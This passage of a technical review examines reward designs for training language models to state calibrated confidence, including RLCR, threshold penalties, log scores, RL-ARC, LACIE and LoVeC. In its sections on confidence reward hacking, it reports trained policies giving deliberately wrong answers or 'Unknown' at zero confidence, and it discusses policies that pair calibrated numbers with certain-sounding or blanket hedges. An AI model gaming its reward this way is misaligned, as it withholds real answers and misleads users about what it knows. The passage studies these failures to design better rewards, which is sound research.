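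This works if the reward model is at least as accurate as the policy. Otherwise, the correction can reward misplaced doubt. After the edit by Fein and colleagues, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above the plain one 87% of the time on the PlausibleQA questions that it ranked incorrectly. If the Vanuatu question is one of these, a policy that reliably identifies Port Vila as the capital would usually get a higher reward for writing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Port Vila" than for stating the answer plainly, because the reward model ranks the answers incorrectly.

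## Rewards that pay for accurate stated confidence

A corrected reward model can still favour the wrong level of confidence, because it may fail to identify the right answer. When questions have known answers, developers can replace the reward model with an answer key. The usual reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

This reward does not depend on stated confidence. "Port Vila, confidence 0.2" and "Port Vila, confidence 1" both receive 1, and Luganville receives 0 at any confidence. "I don't know" also receives 0. If a policy is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ for guessing and 0 for declining, so it should guess even when $p$ is 1%.

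Kalai and colleagues made the same argument about benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). According to *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), their remedy is to state a confidence threshold in the question and deduct points for wrong answers, so that guessing when confidence is below the threshold no longer raises the model's expected score.

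### A penalty for wrong answers

Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose $\lambda$ points. Answering beats declining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\lambda > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

To put this break-even point at a chosen threshold $t$, set

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Threshold $t$ | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
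| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

A policy that assigns Port Vila a 70% probability of being right should answer when $t$ is 0.5, because the expected score from answering is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points. When $t$ is 0.9, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2$ points, so the policy should decline.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model directly on this rule. Each maths problem came with a random threshold between 0 and 1 and an explanation of the penalty, but the model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold. It refused too much even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and at that threshold it was often less accurate than a model trained only on correctness.

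Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training, but the penalty, $t/(1-t)$, probably made the problem worse. If $t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is infinite, so a few problems with thresholds near 1 can outweigh all the others. A model that has not yet learned to adjust to the threshold then gets the highest expected reward by refusing every problem.

A single fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the model learns less from it. One version gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model can maximize this reward without distinguishing a 55% chance of being right from a 95% chance.

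### Correctness minus the Brier score

A reward can instead depend on the number that the policy states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

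$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

This is the correctness reward minus the Brier score. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score alone, the best report is $q = p$, and it earns $p^2$. At $p = 0.7$ the possible reports compare as follows:

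| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 |

When an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, RLCR gives the highest expected reward for reporting 0.7, whereas PPO-C favours a report of 0 or 1. The incentive is weak close to 0.7, since overstating confidence by ten percentage points lowers the expected reward by only 0.01. Gross overclaiming lowers it much more. A policy that claims certainty on an answer with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.80, compared with 0.01 for an honest report.

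Because the expected reward $p^2$ rises with $p$, an honest policy maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be correct. But raising the chance of success from 70% to 80% adds 0.15 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A plain correctness reward adds 0.10 in both cases, so RLCR rewards progress on hard questions less than that reward does, and progress on easy questions more.

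The reward needs the correctness term. With the Brier score alone, an honest policy would earn $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative for any uncertain answer. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, the highest reward available. When Damani and colleagues trained a policy on the Brier score alone, it wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it a perfect Brier score with 0% accuracy.

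### RLCR in and out of distribution

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets of trivia, maths, science and common sense.

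One baseline was the same model trained only on correctness. Another added a classifier, a second model of the same size that read each answer and estimated whether it was right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
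| Correctness only, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but raised it on the other datasets, mostly because of differences in accuracy. The model became much more accurate on HotpotQA, which brought its accuracy closer to its very high stated confidence, but it hardly improved elsewhere. Its AUC of 0.50 means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

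RLCR improved both measures in both settings. The AUC of 0.68 on datasets the model hadn't trained on is notable because stating lower confidence everywhere can reduce a policy's ECE but can't raise its AUC.

An ECE of 0.21 is still high. Damani and colleagues sampled several different answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each. On HotpotQA the total was about 1, as it should be when only one answer can be right, but on other datasets it was often more than 1.

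Averages across datasets can also mislead. On a set of common-sense questions, every method answered about 90% correctly. The model rewarded only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence there, as it did on every dataset, so it looked well calibrated.

The comparison with the classifier was closer after training on maths. Both RLCR and the classifier had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUC (0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues matched that AUC by first showing the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

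The prompt for the analysis might account for some of RLCR's benefit, so Damani and colleagues varied the prompt and the reward separately:

| Training and prompt | ECE on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, no analysis | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 0.34 |
| RLCR, no analysis when tested | 0.09 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. RLCR also led to lower expected calibration error (ECE) than correctness-only training in OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family (0.09 versus 0.38). The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B (0.23 versus 0.36).

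### How a log score can pay for wrong answers

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, and reporting the true probability again maximizes the expected score. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score, and at 100% the log penalty is infinite.

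That severity causes trouble when one adds it to a correctness reward. An honest policy then expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, the expected reward is $0.5 - 0.69$, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets $\ln 1 = 0$. The policy would therefore do better to name a town it knows is not the capital of Vanuatu than to give its best guess and state 50% confidence. The best guess has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above 65%.

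Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing game. The model received up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was never right. With the log score, the model learned to answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was 0. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

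The log-score model didn't collapse on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for ordinary RLCR, and its ECE was 0.07. One likely reason is that the guessing game's prompt offered a deliberately wrong answer and suggested zero confidence for it. On ordinary questions, a policy has to find this strategy by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt*, by Stangel and colleagues (2025), trains stated confidence with a log score alone. According to Damani and colleagues, the method clips the score, which keeps the penalty finite. For example, if a method treats every confidence above 99% as 99%, the penalty for an error is at most 4.6.

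Clipping limits the penalty but doesn't push the policy toward correct answers, because a wrong answer stated with the lowest confidence still receives almost the maximum reward. Stangel and colleagues found that training stays stable and accuracy is maintained if the reward changes only how the model writes its confidence, not the answer. The method then teaches a model to judge answers it can already produce, and any gain in accuracy has to come from other training.

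Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with an adapted version of *Rewarding Doubt*, which used the Brier score in place of the clipped log score and started from their correctness-only model. When the reward applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, both close to RLCR's, but AUC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. This suggests that training the answer and the confidence together helps. The comparison doesn't measure how well *Rewarding Doubt* works in its original form.

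### Averaging over every threshold

Wu and colleagues show that threshold penalties lead to RLCR. After explicit thresholds failed, they stopped putting $t$ in the prompt. Their model always gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the system withholds the answer from the user whenever $q$ is below the user's threshold. They call this behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning.

They also rescaled the penalty so that it stays bounded. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and withholding the answer earns $2t-1$. Showing the answer earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than withholding it earns when $p > t$, as before.

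To turn this into a single reward, they average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The user sees the answer at every threshold below $q$ and doesn't see it at the rest:

$$\int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt \;=\; 2cq - q^2$$

Because $c$ is either 0 or 1, this equals $c - (q-c)^2$, which is the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore rewards a policy as though every degree of caution were equally common among its users. Giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds produces a clipped log reward instead.

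Wu and colleagues tested the trained 4-billion-parameter model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bins. They also tried taking the confidence estimate from PPO's critic instead of from the policy's written output. The critic is a second network trained to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and under a correctness reward that prediction is a probability of being right.

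| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Brier-type reward, stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Correctness only, critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, with a prompt asking for confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The trained model was about as well calibrated as GPT-5 and separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better. The critic's estimate had an even lower calibration error, although the reward had no calibration term.

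For their main result, Wu and colleagues use a different measure, based on how much the ratio of right to wrong answers shown to users improves when the system withholds doubtful ones. They average the numbers of right and wrong answers over all thresholds and take a logarithm of the improvement. The small model trained with the Brier-type reward scored 0.802, and GPT-5 scored 0.207.

An answer with confidence $q$ is shown at a fraction $q$ of the thresholds, so the gain is the logarithm of average confidence on right answers divided by average confidence on wrong ones. If the logarithm is natural, that ratio is about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. Before withholding, GPT-5 gave about 2.1 right answers for every wrong one, and the small model gave 0.65. Withholding would raise these figures to about 2.6 and 1.5. GPT-5's users would still see fewer errors per right answer because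 the small model made many more errors, even though it had become better at recognising them.

Training on maths alone also made the model's stated confidence more accurate on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. AUC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, and smoothed ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459. That ECE is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but clearly worse than Grok-4's 0.307, though Wu and colleagues describe the result as on a par with both. GPT-5 scored 0.098. The small model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an ECE of 0.459 means its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%. The critic's estimate carried over less well, with an ECE of 0.665.

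### Confidence reward hacking

Damani and colleagues saw deliberate wrong answers in a guessing game but not on HotpotQA. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a July 2026 study, shows that the same behaviour can arise on ordinary datasets. It uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a policy answers wrongly, or declines to answer, so that its low confidence matches the outcome.

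The study considers any reward that pays $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. It asks that $f$ rise with confidence, that $g$ fall, and that honesty be the best report. Under those conditions, the most that a policy can expect is $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, and the slope of this function is simply

$$f(p) - g(p)$$

If a right answer is always rewarded at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. It is enough to check this condition at zero confidence, where the gap is smallest, because the reward for a right answer, $f$, rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong one, $g$, falls.

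| Reward | $f(q)$ | $g(q)$ | $f - g$ at zero confidence | Giving up pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 1 | Never |
| RLCR | $1-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | 0 | Never |
| RLCR with the Brier term doubled | $1-2(1-q)^2$ | $-2q^2$ | −1 | $p < 0.5$ |
| Correctness plus log score | $1+\ln q$ | $\ln(1-q)$ | $-\infty$ | $p < 0.65$ |
| Brier score alone | $-(1-q)^2$ | $-q^2$ | −1 | $p < 1$ |

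RLCR only narrowly avoids giving a model a reason to give up on hard questions. If a developer doubled the weight of the Brier term to improve calibration, the model would earn more reward on average by giving up on every question it had less than a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The study trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets and split the results by difficulty. The table shows some of the accuracy results. HotpotQA-Modified is a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing.

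| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier term doubled | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

Rewarding the Brier score alone or the log score alone, which the table omits, drove accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. Doubling the Brier term drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, reduced it greatly on HotpotQA-Modified and changed it little on the other two. Combining correctness with the log score followed the same pattern, except that accuracy also fell moderately on BigMath.

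On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy with the doubled Brier term fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect from a policy that gives up where it is likely to fail. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The accuracy figures alone don't show how many errors were deliberate, but a model that was still attempting every question probably wouldn't lose so much accuracy on hard questions in particular.

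The theory predicts a policy's incentive better than its behavior. With the Brier term doubled, giving up earns more reward than trying when the chance of a correct answer is below 50%. Only about a third of the answers to hard BigMath questions were correct, yet accuracy on them hardly changed. The policy may not have tried giving up often enough to learn that it earned more reward. The study doesn't establish when hacking emerges.

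The log score can also work with a smaller weight. Multiplying it by about 0.19, as the study did, removes the model's incentive to give up except on answers that are almost certainly wrong. Accuracy then stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

Rewards that pass the test can still lead to different habits. One gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The best report is again $p$, but at $p = 0.7$, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while reporting 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. Under RLCR, either mistake lowers it by 0.04. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overstatement more generally produced less overconfident models. The logarithmic reward also lowered accuracy on DeepMath's easy questions from 53.1% to 33.1%, although it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

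### Separate confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report that models trained with RLCR remain overconfident on unfamiliar kinds of question and lose some accuracy. Their method asks for two numbers: $q$, the confidence in the answer, and $r$, the confidence in the reasoning that led to it. It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(q-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2pt] \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,r^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

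A right answer earns most when the two numbers agree, and a wrong answer costs more if the model trusted its reasoning. Lee and Lee trained models on maths and tested them on six maths sets and six sets of other questions. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
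| Behavioural calibration | 54.8% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 47.0% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

In these tests, RLCR lowered maths accuracy by two points, where Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss. The drop was larger for a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs: accuracy was 59.5% after correctness-only training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC. The proof that RLCR doesn't sacrifice accuracy for calibration applies to the best possible policy, which real training may not reach.

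RL-ARC had the lowest ECE in each of these comparisons, but part of the reason may be that its reward favours understatement. Suppose a policy has one estimate $p$ of its chance of being right, and both penalty weights equal $\lambda$. Its best choice of $r$ is $pq$, and its best answer confidence is then

$$q = \frac{p}{1+\lambda\,p(1-p)}$$

The stated confidence that maximizes expected reward is below $p$ whenever the policy is uncertain. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a policy that is right 70% of the time maximizes its expected reward by stating 63%. The reward is therefore no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer confidence, but with equal weights it still gives the policy no incentive to answer wrongly.

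Understatement would help a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions. It would also explain why, on the non-maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a lower ECE with RL-ARC (0.16) than with RLCR (0.20), while its AUC was 0.54 with both, barely better than guessing. The Qwen3-8B result is stronger evidence that the second number is informative, because on the same non-maths sets ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17 and AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

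### Credit for the answer and for the number

RLCR gives each response a single reward, which training applies to every word in the response. Suppose a policy trained with GRPO samples four correct answers to one question. Three have a stated confidence of 0.9 and receive a reward of 0.99 each, while the fourth has a stated confidence of 0.2 and receives 0.36. The fourth reward is well below the group's average of 0.83, so training discourages that response's correct solution as well as its low confidence.

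Pavlenko and colleagues avoid this by giving the solution and the confidence separate credit. They train the solution only on correctness. They train the analysis and the stated confidence only on the Brier score, comparing right answers with other right answers and wrong ones with other wrong ones, so the calibration term can't push the policy towards a wrong solution. They report accuracy and ECE similar to RLCR's for three Qwen2.5 models, so the separation seems to make training less sensitive to the choice of reward without making the model better.

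Separate credit doesn't help with confidence values that the model rarely writes, since reinforcement learning seldom gets to reward them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use supervised training instead. After the model has answered, they read the probability $\pi_i$ that it gives to each number $i$ from 0 to 100 as its next word, and minimise the average Brier score over all of them:

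$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i\left(c - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Each answer gives feedback on every possible confidence number, including numbers the model would almost never have written. Li and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. They didn't compare their method with RLCR, and their loss has no term for improving the accuracy of answers.

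### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need a checker to mark answers right or wrong, and they teach a policy to state how likely its answer is to be marked right. An exact-match checker that expects "Port Vila" might reject "Port-Vila, on the island of Efate". If a checker rejects one right answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one, a policy that is right 80% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 72% confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers because checker errors could destabilise training.

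A long answer can also be partly right. Wu and colleagues adapted their method to multi-step solutions where the answer key covers only the final result. The model outputs a confidence for each step, and the method combines these into one number for the Brier-type reward.

Multiplying the confidences works poorly for individual steps. A wrong ten-step solution with 80% confidence in every step has a combined confidence of 11%, which is suitably low even though the confidence in each step is high. If the combined confidence is instead the lowest of the ten, the model has to give at least one step 11% to get the same result. Training with the minimum produced confidences that better separated right steps from wrong ones. With GPT-5 judging each step on BeyondAIME, AUC was 0.617 before training, 0.741 after training with multiplication and 0.788 after training with the minimum.

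Even this depends on a final result that a program can check. A question such as whether to accept a job in Port Vila may have no agreed answer, so a developer would have to go back to human raters, a reward model or a language model judge.

### The number and the sentence around it

The reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence number. "I'm certain it's Luganville. Confidence: 0.3" receives −0.09, and so does "I'm not sure, but I think it's Luganville. Confidence: 0.3." A policy can therefore get the highest possible reward by giving calibrated numbers alongside sentences that always sound certain. Training would then not help a user who reads only the sentences.

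Training on percentages may still partly carry over to words. Li and colleagues trained models to state their confidence as percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. These labels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels from the other methods they tested, though slightly less well than percentages did. But the prompt still explicitly asked the models to state their confidence.

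RLCR's written analysis is closer to ordinary prose. To test whether it was informative, Damani and colleagues removed the confidence scores and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with text from the RLCR model than with text from the correctness-only model, which had no analysis. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either, perhaps because it could detect weaknesses in the solution without the analysis. The analysis may therefore help a reader who can't check the reasoning, but it appears in a separate field after the answer, and RLCR doesn't reward the model for expressing those doubts in the answer itself.

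## Rewarding hedges that match what the model knows

RLCR rewards the stated number but not the wording around it, so researchers have also tried to reward the wording. This is harder because a scoring rule takes a probability as input, and "probably" has no fixed one.

Long answers add another difficulty. If a paragraph about Vanuatu makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. "Some of this may be wrong" describes that paragraph fairly, but it doesn't tell a reader which claim to check. A policy could open every answer that way and almost never be wrong. Similarly, stating 60% confidence on every question can be perfectly calibrated but close to useless.

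A reward for wording can therefore go wrong if the policy hedges everything, hedges carefully only in the part of the text that affects its reward, or hedges in ways that have little to do with its own uncertainty.

### How stable a marker's accuracy is

The simplest approach would be to give each hedge a fixed probability, such as 70% for "probably", and apply the Brier score. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such fixed values would stay accurate even if a developer fitted them to each model. They define a marker's confidence as the percentage of answers containing it that are correct. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" on 31 questions from one dataset and got 20 of them right, so the marker's confidence on that dataset was about 65%.

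They measured this for seven models on seven datasets, including school maths, medicine and law. They then used each marker's accuracy as the model's confidence on new questions from the same dataset or a different one. For comparison, they also asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

| Source of confidence | Average ECE | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Marker's accuracy on the same dataset | 0.082 | 0.048–0.106 |
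| Marker's accuracy on another dataset | 0.177 | 0.104–0.248 |
| Number stated by the model | 0.166 | 0.076–0.245 |

The comparison in the first row, where words look better than numbers, is unfair because only the markers were fitted to the dataset. A marker can also get a low ECE just by matching the model's average accuracy on that dataset. This seems to explain much of the result, since a marker's accuracy correlated with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset at 0.76 on average.

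The spread of the accuracies supports this. The standard deviation was 20% of the mean across different markers within one dataset, and 23% for the same marker across different datasets. If the mean is 70%, these are 14 and 16 percentage points, so accuracy varies at least as much with the subject as with the phrase.

Even the order of the markers varied between datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 and only 0.37 for the best model. Rare markers didn't cause this, because the average was still 0.21 for markers used at least 100 times.

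The study tested existing models without training them to use markers consistently, so its results don't rule out calibrating words. But a reward that assigns each phrase a fixed probability could favour the wrong phrases on a new subject. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) replaces the single probability with a distribution of perceived confidence, estimated by several language models, and rewrites answers with phrases that fit the desired confidence level. This accounts for vagueness in how readers interpret "probably", but not for changes in how often the model is right when it uses the word.

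### Rewarding a reader's forecast

A reward can avoid the dictionary by measuring what a reader learns from the text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its answers can make calibrated forecasts. Their training works like this:

1. Take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request, such as "Write a paragraph about the capital of Vanuatu."
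2. Have the policy write the paragraph.
3. Give a reader the paragraph and the original question, and have the reader assign probabilities to possible answers.
4. Reward the policy with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

In symbols, the reward is

$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the paragraph, $y$ the right answer and $f(x,z)_y$ the probability that the reader gives it. Here are some possible forecasts for Port Vila:

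| What the paragraph conveys | Reader's probability for Port Vila | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| It's Port Vila | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Probably Port Vila, possibly Luganville | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Either one, equally likely | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| It's Luganville | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The log score for stated confidence could reward a model for giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. This reward prevents that because it depends only on the probability the reader assigns to the true answer. "I don't know" also scores badly, since it gives the reader no reason to favour the true answer, Port Vila.

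Human readers would be too slow for training, so Band and colleagues trained two models to imitate a larger model's forecasts. One extracts the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other assigns each a probability. To prepare the policy, they also sampled many paragraphs from the starting model, had a larger model summarise them, stating each claim with confidence based on how often it appeared, and then used the summaries for supervised training.

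They applied the method to Llama 2 7B and compared the resulting model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. The ECE scores in the table are based on the readers' forecasts, except for biographies, where they are based on the confidence expressed in each claim.

| Test | Correctness reward: accuracy | ECE | Reader-based reward: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
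| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 0.37 | 64.7% | 0.11 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.40 | 60.1% | 0.12 |
| Science exams, simulated reader | 56.1% | 0.44 | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated reader | 38.0% | 0.62 | 38.9% | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 0.60 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

With the correctness reward, accuracy and ECE add up to about 100% in every row, so readers treated nearly everything as certain. The reader-based method reduced ECE without lowering accuracy, and results with human readers closely match the simulated ones. But much of this reduction came from the supervised stage. With human readers, ECE was already 0.163 before reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.116.

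### A listener who accepts or rejects

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) simplified the reader's job to accepting or rejecting an answer. They sampled ten responses from Mistral-7B to each of 10,000 trivia questions and used a second copy of the model as the listener. They instructed the listener to ignore what it knew, but it had difficulty doing so, so they also replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder. This made the listener rely mostly on how the response sounded.

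They compared responses to the same question by this order:

1. Right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (tied)
2. Right and rejected
3. Wrong and accepted

Training Mistral-7B with DPO on about 14,000 such preferences raised the AUC of the listener's acceptance probability from 0.54 to 0.74. DPO training based only on whether answers were right reached 0.58, so most of the gain came from including the listener.

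Five people then judged answers from the original and trained models. Leaving out questions they already knew, they accepted these answers:

| Mistral-7B | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 |
| After LACIE | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 |

The study is direct evidence that training on tone can protect people from wrong answers without making them reject right ones, although it is small. Some of the improvement may come from replies such as "I don't know", since the trained model declined to answer about 25% of the trivia questions in the automated test, up from 0.8% before training.

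The tie at the top of the order is a weakness because an unsure response that names Luganville is worth as much as a confident one that names Port Vila. The preferences therefore don't reward the policy for finding the right answer instead of hedging a wrong one. In practice, the trained models' accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed about the same.

### A confidence score for every sentence

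Newer work by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trains a model to put a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They chose numbers because programs can read them easily and because the sentences themselves needn't change. A language model checks each sentence against web pages or Wikipedia and gives it a factuality score $f_i$ between 0 and 1. If $c_i$ is the stated confidence and there are $n$ sentences, the main reward, apart from rescaling, is

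$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f_i\ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)\Big]$$

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO using this reward, plus smaller rewards for informativeness and format. In a DPO version, both texts in a pair contain the same sentences, but the preferred text has the fact-checker's scores and the other has random wrong scores. The table shows ECE, adapted for sentences that are partly right, and the rank correlation between confidence and factuality.

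| Method | Training topics: ECE | Correlation | Biographies: ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| Supervised training | 0.151 | 0.59 | 0.261 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 0.082 | 0.63 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0.054 | 0.62 | 0.061 | 0.67 |

"Training topics" means new entities from the dataset used in training. Zhang and colleagues say that both trained models beat every baseline on all measures, but the original model had a lower ECE than GRPO on these topics. The original model's scores barely tracked which sentences were true, so its average confidence probably happened to be close to its average accuracy. The scores from both trained models were a much better guide to which sentences to doubt.

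### Honesty rubrics and what the judge must know

Many requests have no answer key or reference page. For these, a developer can give a language model judge an honesty rubric for rating how well an answer's confidence fits its correctness. Some pipelines that make preference data already use honesty to guide answers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models write candidate answers, each guided by a randomly chosen principle of helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, and a large language model compares pairs of answers in place of human raters.

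An honesty rubric works only as well as the judge can tell whether the answer is right. Suppose it gives 1 point to plain right answers and hedged wrong ones, and 0 to the rest. The policy is right with probability $p$, and the judge correctly classifies its answer with probability $j$, whether the answer is right or wrong. The expected advantage of a plain answer over a hedged one is then

$$(2p-1)(2j-1)$$

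If an answer has only a 20% chance of being right, hedging it gains 0.6 points with a perfect judge, 0.12 with a judge that is right 60% of the time, and nothing with a judge that guesses at random. If the 60% judge also deducts 0.15 points for hedging, the policy scores higher by stating its probably wrong answer plainly.

A judge that is consistently wrong about a fact is worse than one that guesses, because it rewards hedges on right answers, as a misinformed reward model does. Giving the judge a reference answer would fix this for a factual question, but for a long answer it needs evidence for each claim. Even a judge with all the facts can't tell from one response whether the policy knew the answer or guessed. It would need something like several answers from the same policy to the same question.

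The main results from Melikidze and colleagues cover maths, instruction following, truthfulness, chat quality and reward model accuracy. They show that the data can train useful models, but they don't show whether those models hedge when they should.

### Hedging everything

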